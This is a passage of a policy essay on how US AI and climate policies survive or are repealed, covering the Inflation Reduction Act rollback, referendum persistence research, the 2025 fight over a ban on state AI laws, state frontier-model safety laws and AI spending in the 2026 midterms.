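In 2022 Democrats wrote a climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, meant to create its own defenders. It offered tax credits to companies that produced clean power or made batteries and solar panels, and to people who bought electric cars. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) cite estimates of up to $730 billion over ten years in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy*. No Republican in Congress voted for the law, but Democrats knew that much of the investment would go to Republican areas, which had open land for factories. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, those areas were expected to receive 85 per cent of the investment and 68 per cent of the jobs. Bharat Ramamurti, who worked on the policy in Biden's White House, said officials had wanted "the maximum political constituency"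 (Olorunnipa, *Biden’s climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*).

In December 2024 Biden predicted that undoing the investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound" for Trump. A month later Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, partly because of the money going to their districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans defended the credits in a letter, and 14 of them did so again in May.

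On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that cancelled or phased out nearly everything in the climate law. The bill would have failed if one Republican supporter of the law's credits had switched sides. Thirteen of the fourteen voted for it, and the last missed the vote but had meant to vote yes, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who had also supported the credits, voted yes although his district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the law.

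The Senate restored some of the credits in June (Phenomenal World, 2025). Senators added a tax on wind and solar projects in the last days of the debate, then removed it before the vote on 1 July. Vance had to break a tie because three Republicans voted no (Fortune, 2025). Senator Shaheen's office published the new end dates for the wind, solar and car credits, and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* covers most of the others.

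| Credit | Under the 2022 law | Under the July 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Phase-out from 2032 at the earliest | Ends for projects that start after 4 July 2026 and open after 2027 |
| Electric cars, new and used | Until the end of 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Clean hydrogen | Five more years to start building | Building must start by the end of 2027 |
| Factory production of batteries and solar parts | Into the early 2030s | Mostly kept, with limits on ties to China |
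| New nuclear and geothermal plants | Full credit for building into 2033 | Same timetable, with limits on foreign ties |
| Carbon capture | More for burying carbon dioxide than for using it | Equal pay, including for use in oil wells |

Both sides had lobbied hard. E&E News' *‘Fight of our lives’* lists the battery maker Energizer, the chemical company Johnson Matthey and a clean-energy buyers' association among those that hired new lobbyists to defend the credits. The House Freedom Caucus, a hard-right Republican group, mocked Energizer for choosing Democrats. Alex Epstein, a writer who campaigns for fossil fuels and opposed the credits, took part in a June briefing with Senate Republicans and the White House chief of staff, CNN (2025) reported. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who voted against the bill, complained that people who "haven't worked a day in business" were setting energy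 policy, according to Inside Climate News' *On Senate Floor, Tillis Offered Inside Look Into the Lobbying*.

The oil industry wanted to keep some of the credits. Its main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, spent $2.1 million between April and June lobbying on issues including credits for carbon capture, hydrogen and clean fuels (Axios, 2025). S&P Global reports that it pressed for a bigger payment to companies that pump captured carbon dioxide underground to force out more oil, and that six Republican senators backed the increase. Congress raised that payment while cutting support for wind and solar. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, defended geothermal power, which borrows drilling techniques from the oil industry (CFR, *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*, 2025).

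The pattern suggests that jobs in a Republican district protected a credit less than the backing of an industry that Republicans already saw as an ally. Cost is another plausible explanation, because Congress was looking for money to pay for tax cuts. Wind and solar supply most new American generating capacity, so ending their credits saved far more than ending those for geothermal plants, which hardly exist yet. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under Biden, told Inside Climate News in *What Does the ‘Big Beautiful’ Debate Tell Us About the Politics* that the climate law was expensive "because it was so damn successful". When more companies claimed a credit, it had more defenders, but Congress could also save more by ending it.

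Republican districts did protect some of the law's benefits. The credit for factory production, which paid many of the new plants directly, fared better than the credits for their customers. Seventeen of the twenty districts due to receive the most investment from it had Republican representatives, all of whom voted for the bill. They kept much of the factory credit but gave up the credits that helped sell the factories' products. Wind and solar developers got a year to start building and defeated the extra tax. Colin Hayes, a lobbyist for clean-energy companies, told E&E News that "anything north of complete repeal was a win", since every Republican had opposed the original law.

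The plan may mainly have needed more time. A battery plant that Honda and LG were building in rural Ohio had hired about 450 of an eventual 2,200 workers when the House voted, so most of the people who might have called their representative were not working there yet. Olorunnipa found little public campaigning for the climate law and noted that it had never become widely known. The law was less than three years old, while the Affordable Care Act had been in place for seven years when Republicans failed to repeal it.

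### Policies that last because attention moves on

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford, gathered the histories of more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. According to his abstract, reprinted in *Persistence in policy* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, passing a referendum raises by more than 40 percentage points the chance that a policy is in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

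Simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would give a misleading answer. The winners were usually more popular, so states would have been more likely to adopt them sooner or later anyway. Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. He took votes that came within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass. A proposal with 50.4 per cent of the vote and one with 49.6 per cent probably had about the same support, and rain on polling day might have swapped their fortunes. One became law and the other did not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the vote itself must have caused any later difference between them:

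effect after t years = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed on a later attempt in the first few decades, and after that the gap hardly changed.

Freitas-Groff found little evidence that policies persisted because voters had changed their minds or because the policies had built up support. The evidence best fitted the explanation that interest in a subject peaks around the referendum and then falls, so few people try to reopen the question. Whoever gets a subject onto the ballot therefore has a lot of influence over what the law will be decades later. Policies that had more news coverage before the election campaign persisted less, as did those that directly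 affected more people, though these differences were modest. Persistence did not vary with a policy's rated importance or its forecast effect on the state budget.

When campaigners stay interested, as in land conservation, they can return to the ballot after a defeat. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) also compared close votes, and found that places where a conservation measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed. When a later measure passes, the original defeat matters less.

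The Freitas-Groff result measures how much the first vote mattered, not how safe the policy was. Suppose one state narrowly approves free school meals and its neighbour narrowly rejects them. Ten years later the neighbour votes again and approves them, and both states keep the meals for the next ninety years because parents would be furious to lose them. The measured effect of the first vote after a century is zero, even though the policy was secure. Policies with strong defenders may therefore show little persistence on this measure, so the study doesn't refute Patashnik. It does suggest that many policies survive without any defenders.

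### Forgetting and executive power

The same test doesn't work for executive orders. A president either signs an order or does not, so there are no narrowly failed orders to compare with narrowly passed ones. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of state and federal legislation, but he also found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. The first decision seems to have a less lasting effect when politicians can bargain over the details.

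The bigger problem is how little effort it takes to cancel an executive order. To undo a state law, opponents have to gather signatures and run a campaign, or persuade a majority of legislators, and most people who mildly dislike the law will not bother. Trump's staff only had to add the AI order to a list. A change of president also guarantees some attention, because new officials go through the previous administration's orders looking for ones to cancel. Most orders still survive the next presidential term, perhaps partly because people forget them, but a candidate does not forget an order he has promised at a rally to cancel.

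Technology can make a policy obsolete while it stays in force. If developers had learned to make dangerous models with much less computing power than the threshold in Order 14110, an unnoticed rule would have stayed in force but missed those models. Its supporters would have needed someone in government to keep updating the threshold, which would have made it hard for the rule to go unnoticed.

### What the 2023 AI policies had to protect them

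Order 14110 had few beneficiaries who would notice its loss. The public stood to gain from the prevention of accidents, as it did from the prevention of financial crises under Dodd-Frank, and the reports meant to prevent those accidents were secret. The reporting duty was too light to make companies reorganise the way airlines did after deregulation in 1978, so none lost an investment when it ended.

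The order did not escape attention either. The network that had promoted AI safety in Washington worked quietly, but Biden acted on its concerns very publicly, putting the reporting duty in an order that also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights. The Republican platform denounced the whole order. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that a party defeated on a policy has a reason to keep fighting it, because parties exist to mobilise voters. Republicans could oppose the reporting duty without mentioning it by attacking the order as a Democratic package.

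Biden could have had Commerce send its 2024 survey under the older order that already allowed such surveys, instead of signing a new one. The survey might then have gone unnoticed in January 2025. But an obscure survey can also end unnoticed, when a new head of the bureau stops sending it.

The work that survived best attracted less attention. NIST continued its work on AI standards under laws that few voters have heard of. The British institute was known more to specialists than to voters, and its work on bias disappeared with little public protest. So low visibility protects a policy only until someone with power over it takes an interest, and then it makes the policy easier to end.

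### Evaluators, standards bodies and companies

Patashnik and Zelizer point out that a rule with thinly spread benefits can still last if it brings substantial income to the people who carry it out, because they then have a reason to protect it. Accounting firms, for example, have earned fees from additional audits of large companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Much of the act is still in force, though in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from one of the most expensive audits.

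Order 14110 created no such business, because companies tested their own models and did not have to pay anyone outside. If it had required outside evaluators, they would have had fees to defend, but they would still have been a small lobby with very few customers. Evaluators who earn their income from a testing requirement also have more reason to keep it in place than to keep it rigorous, particularly if the companies choose who tests them.

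Standards bodies could create firmer commitments. Once a company has trained its staff to a standard and its customers have written that standard into their contracts, abandoning it costs money. Similar adaptation made airline deregulation last. But companies adapt slowly, and the US AI Safety Institute was only about 19 months old when Lutnick renamed it. A company can also keep following a voluntary standard after the government loses interest, so it has no pressing reason to lobby for the agency that wrote it.

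The policies of 2023 won AI companies as defenders, but the companies were selective. Many lobbied to put the American institute into law, but no leading developer campaigned for compulsory reports. Oil companies had been similarly selective about the climate law, and large banks reportedly wanted Dodd-Frank weakened rather than repealed, because some government oversight gave them cover. Government testing can help an AI company in the same way, by letting it tell customers that officials have examined its model, but a duty to disclose dangerous results offers the company much less.

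A company may still defend a duty it dislikes if it has already spent money to comply and repeal would spare a rival the expense. Complying with the reporting duty cost too little for this to matter. A rule requiring months of outside testing before release might have given careful developers a reason to hold their rivals to it, but they would first have had to accept it, and in 2023 the companies had agreed only to promises they could drop.

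## The fight to keep state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and Meta had both joined the campaign to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. In the summer of 2025, however, the top priority for them and other large technology companies was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The White House and Republican leaders in both houses of Congress backed the ban, but organised opponents defeated it within weeks. This is the closest example in AI of supporters saving a threatened policy.

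Congress had passed very few laws specifically about AI, so most American rules came from the states. The Markup cites a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016. California had 20 laws at risk from the ban and 30 proposals before its legislature. Supporters of the ban, including David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, wanted preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. They argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China.

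Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticised Biden's AI order as law by decree, proposed a ban on state AI laws in 2024, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put the ban into Trump's budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted yes and said in June that she had not known the ban was in the bill. Guthrie later admitted that "we didn't socialize it" enough among Republicans, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that the ban still got further than many of its supporters had expected.

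### Four Republican votes

Senators cannot filibuster a budget bill, so it needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about policy rather than money. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. To get a share of $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure and broadband, states would have had to pause their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who had ruled out the first version of Mike Lee's land sale, accepted the condition, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

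Opponents now needed a majority to remove the ban. Republicans held 53 seats and an amendment fails on a tie, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans to join them. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republicans who had openly opposed the ban from the start of the Senate debate, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep certain laws on children's safety online and on the use of a person's image or voice without consent. In 2024, with the support of Nashville's music business, Tennessee had become the first state to pass a law protecting singers' voices from AI imitation.

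The exemptions applied only to state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could use this condition to challenge almost any law written about AI, even one that seems exempt because it protects children. For example, if a state required chatbot companies to check users' ages before allowing romantic conversations, a company could argue in court that the law burdens AI disproportionately because it applies only to chatbots.

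LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis that night arguing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. The next day the Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) attacked the same wording. A letter from 130 organisations also attacked it, and IAPP credits the letter with changing Blackburn's mind. Cruz would not remove the words, and on Monday night she withdrew from the deal.

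Cruz could still have won that evening. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post about the vote, quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican votes against the ban, one fewer than its opponents needed. Cruz told him, "The night is young." But Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing an amendment to strike the ban, and Republican support collapsed within hours. Cruz gave up and voted for the amendment, which passed 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, who was voting against every amendment on principle, cast the only vote against it.

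The 99 votes against the ban include that of the senator who wrote the Senate's version of it, and many of the others who voted against it did not oppose it until the outcome was clear. About 50 votes is a better measure of the opposition on Monday evening.

### Who did the work

The opponents with the most standing were state officials, including 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors by Inside Privacy's count. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had responded mildly to the repeal of Biden's order, did much of the organising. According to ARI's own account (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*), it helped bring together 260 state legislators and more than 130 groups, and gathered over 25,000 petitions from voters. It also arranged a press conference for Republican state lawmakers five days before the vote.

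The Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals, children's safety groups and the Heritage Foundation all opposed the ban. Daniel Cochrane, the Heritage analyst who had objected to the secrecy of Biden's order, was now on the same side as several of the order's supporters. Musicians' advocates also opposed the ban. *NYT*, a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, later called the ban and the preemption behind it "the largest regulatory power grab in history".

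Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". He said he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. He and Bannon reportedly called Blackburn's office on the Monday.

The safety advocates supplied people who could analyze a legal text overnight and knew whom to send the analysis to. The same circle had these insider skills in January 2025, but this time the analysis went to groups with members and to officials who answered to their own voters.

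### Why the ban failed

Public opinion alone explains little of the outcome. Majorities had wanted AI regulation since 2023, but that had not protected Biden's order. ARI's 25,000 petitions come to roughly one for every 13,000 Americans. Calls from Bannon's audience may have mattered more, because the callers were the Republican senators' own voters.

State officials had a stronger motive than most voters did. The ban would have taken away powers that governors and attorneys general were using or might want later, and they did not need campaigners to explain the budget bill to them. It also threatened those powers in states that had hardly regulated AI. Blackburn may have had a personal stake too, since she announced her run for governor of Tennessee five weeks after the vote. But state interests cannot be the whole explanation, because the bill still cut Medicaid, which states help pay for,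 after senators removed the ban on state AI laws that morning.

Blackburn's conduct suggests that concrete harms motivated her. She accepted the ban while she believed that children and performers were safe, and withdrew her support when lawyers persuaded her that they were not. For this reason Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* calls the result a victory for opponents of the technology companies more than for AI safety. It argues that a ban covering only state laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. The model for such laws was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Transformer is probably right about Blackburn, but it is less clear that Congress as a whole would have agreed, because other Republicans had broader objections. Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of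 in ten years, and that tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous".

The ban would have needed at least seven Democratic votes outside a budget bill, and would never have come close to getting them. But putting it in a budget bill made Republican leaders depend on almost every one of their own members. The whole bill passed by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so any Republican who voted yes could have defeated it by voting no. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but the White House did not delay its tax bill to save the deal.

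The state officials probably mattered most, because they had made opposition respectable for Republicans before Blackburn had to choose. But she might have kept to the deal if not for the worry about children, and Cruz might not have needed her if there had been five more Republican senators.

### An order against state laws

Supporters of the ban tried again that November through the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) describes opponents ranging from progressive Democrats to Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley. Congress left the ban out of the bill, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead.

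The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. Trump's officials were using the same threat against net neutrality laws. The White House said it would leave alone laws that protected children and consumers or prevented fraud.

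A presidential order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law only if Congress has legislated or an agency acts under a power that Congress gave it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote within days that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Trump's lawyers therefore have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already forbids the state law.

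In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed in a draft policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is void wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had passed the act in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about people. The commission argued that such a law pushes developers to alter accurate answers, which deceives customers in violation of federal law. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

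By then Colorado had already backed down. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and on 14 May, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC judged that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the commission was targeting a law that no longer existed. The lawsuits may only have hastened the retreat, since Colorado had already postponed the act once and Polis had had doubts about it from the day he signed it.

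In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's case against Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This is hard to reconcile with the promise to spare laws that protect consumers.

Most states were not deterred. In June an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported that state legislators, some of them Republican, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit's staff will have their own reasons to defend those laws.

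### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

The ban of 2025 offered the states nothing in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

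The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and lists two other California laws that it would preempt in whole or in part. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction between federalizing and preempting in the draft's text, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption could reach all three safety laws.

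Safety groups liked part of the draft and opposed the rest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

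On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

This is almost exactly the ban that Transformer bet would pass, one limited to extreme risks that leaves child safety alone. It had not become law by early December 2026, but that is only weak evidence against the bet, because the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and also imposes federal duties, which some Republicans may dislike more than they dislike state laws.

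On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan said she wanted the bill to set a floor, like the federal minimum wage, which lets states require higher pay but not permit lower pay. A ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress, which was Carson's complaint about the June draft. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would still have to decide when a state law is "more protective".

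In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune was drafting a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text by mid-September. That month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.

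### What the states kept

None of the three state safety laws was in force when the Senate voted in July 2025. If the ban had passed, they would probably not exist in their present form. State governors and legislators changed each of them along the way.

| Law | Stronger or earlier version | Version that became law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, September 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have made developers able to shut a model down and liable for some catastrophic harms | Public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
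| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million for a first violation | No such ban; fines of up to $1 million; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | California's and New York's laws, which require no outside audit | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained the weaker terms in exchange for signing the RAISE Act. She signed it about a week after Trump's order, so federal pressure did not stop it, but the technology industry had lobbied against the stronger version for months. Illinois then went further than either of the other states. Its bill passed with almost no opposition, and its Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent,"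 she told the Associated Press.

### A signature and a statute

California's SB 53 restored part of Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025. Like the order, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans instead of reporting to the government in confidence, as the order required. By early December 2026, Trump and his allies had been trying to override state AI laws for about a year and a half, and SB 53 was still in force.

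Much of the difference is legal. Trump needs a majority in Congress, a judge who accepts his lawyers' argument, or California's own legislature to remove SB 53. Each route gives the law's defenders time to organise and a decision they can influence. The defenders of Executive Order 14110 could only try to persuade Trump, who revoked it. The next president can revoke his order against state laws in the same way.

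Being a statute protected Colorado's AI Act much less. Legislators replaced it while the lawsuits were still pending, and the groups that wanted to keep it could not hold a majority in the state legislature. Congress could also replace all three state safety laws with a single law. Their provisions would then depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary could neglect them without repealing anything.

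Under Trahan's bill, any state attorney general who opts in would receive the companies' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. New York, for example, could then enforce the law even if the commerce secretary lost interest in it.

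## AI as an issue in the 2026 US elections

Trahan's bill will go to the Congress chosen on 3 November 2026, in the first national election since Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Democrats won both houses. AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the campaign, but many of the candidates they backed lost. Some Republicans probably lost votes because of anger about data centres, but there is little sign that anyone lost a seat for opposing rules on dangerous models.

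### Two networks of donors

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million, including money for nonprofits that keep their donors secret.

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. A month earlier, the Senate had rejected a ban that would have had much the same effect on state laws. The network's main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to press for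 stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, helps lead it.

Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Safety advocates now had far more money than in 2023, but much of it came from a company they wanted to regulate. A donor can also stop giving, just as a company could drop its promises to the White House.

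AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million to that year's campaigns.

### Why a win rate says little

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters, CNBC reported. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one.

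Most of these candidates were likely to win anyway. Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates, 18 with a 95 per cent chance of winning and two with an even chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 18 of them to win, a success rate of 90 per cent. The committee can then tell members of Congress that it rarely loses, and some may believe it.

Both AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

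The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. Sledge found that by late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, and the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of them. The $250 million was mostly cryptocurrency money, including more than $64 million spent on one Senate race in Ohio. AI groups spent money in nine of the twelve races.

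| Race | AI money | Position | Outcome for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
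| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
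| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promoted AI, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stricter rules. Leading the Future lost both of its races, and Public First won two of three. But a group that opposed the Republican in all nine races would have won eight, so the results are better evidence about the parties than about either network's views on AI.

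Both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). The safety side may have judged that other subjects won more votes. If so, its spending could elect friendly legislators, but people who saw the advertisements would not learn that there was an AI policy to defend.

### The primary in Manhattan

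The most expensive fight over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Pro-safety committees spent $19 million to support him, according to Fortune (2026), and about $15 million of that came from Public First. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote.

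Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it gained little else. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. He told both AI companies from the podium, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, in an article republished by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not name Bores and praised "strong and smart guardrails".

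Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI safety law can bring $8 million in hostile advertising, which few of them could match without a rich ally. But voters had not rejected the law's purpose, since they chose a candidate with similar aims. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that future candidates would back away from safety. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

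### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The count is CNBC's, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centre measures and Illinois held seven. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres.

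More Perfect Union, a media group that campaigns for workers, counted 47 local measures on data centres, 44 of which had passed a week after the election. Its report, *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), puts the share of voters who favoured some restriction at 77 per cent. Only 265,967 people voted on the measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 each and roughly one in 400 of those who vote in a typical midterm. Towns also tend to hold these votes where residents already object to a project. But support for restrictions extends beyond those towns. In October, 71 per cent of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

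The reasons people gave for opposing data centres mostly concerned their own bills and surroundings. Trapnell lists the demand for water and electricity, the land the buildings take up, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters also cited local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also lists pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years.

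### Electricity bills and dangerous models

Little of this opposition to data centres translates into support for rules on dangerous models. If Piqua bans data centres, a company can train the same model in another county, with the same safety tests or none. The ban would satisfy the Piqua voter who objected to the noise, but not someone worried about AI-designed weapons.

Republicans in Congress responded to the anger with the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, which would have stopped households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill failed, and Husted lost his seat. If it had passed, it could have satisfied many of the angriest voters without requiring any AI safety tests.

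Politicians' views divide the same way. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centres, but the two parties were close on safety and regulation.

The two causes partly overlap. A national moratorium would slow the growth of the computing power used to train larger models, which some safety advocates want. Both causes also draw on distrust of the same companies. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog on corporate power, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people hated both the data centres and systems that their makers say will automate jobs and "maybe kill us all". Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat for the Democrats, called AI the most important issue of the election, but tied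 it to jobs and the cost of living.

### Whether AI cost anyone a seat

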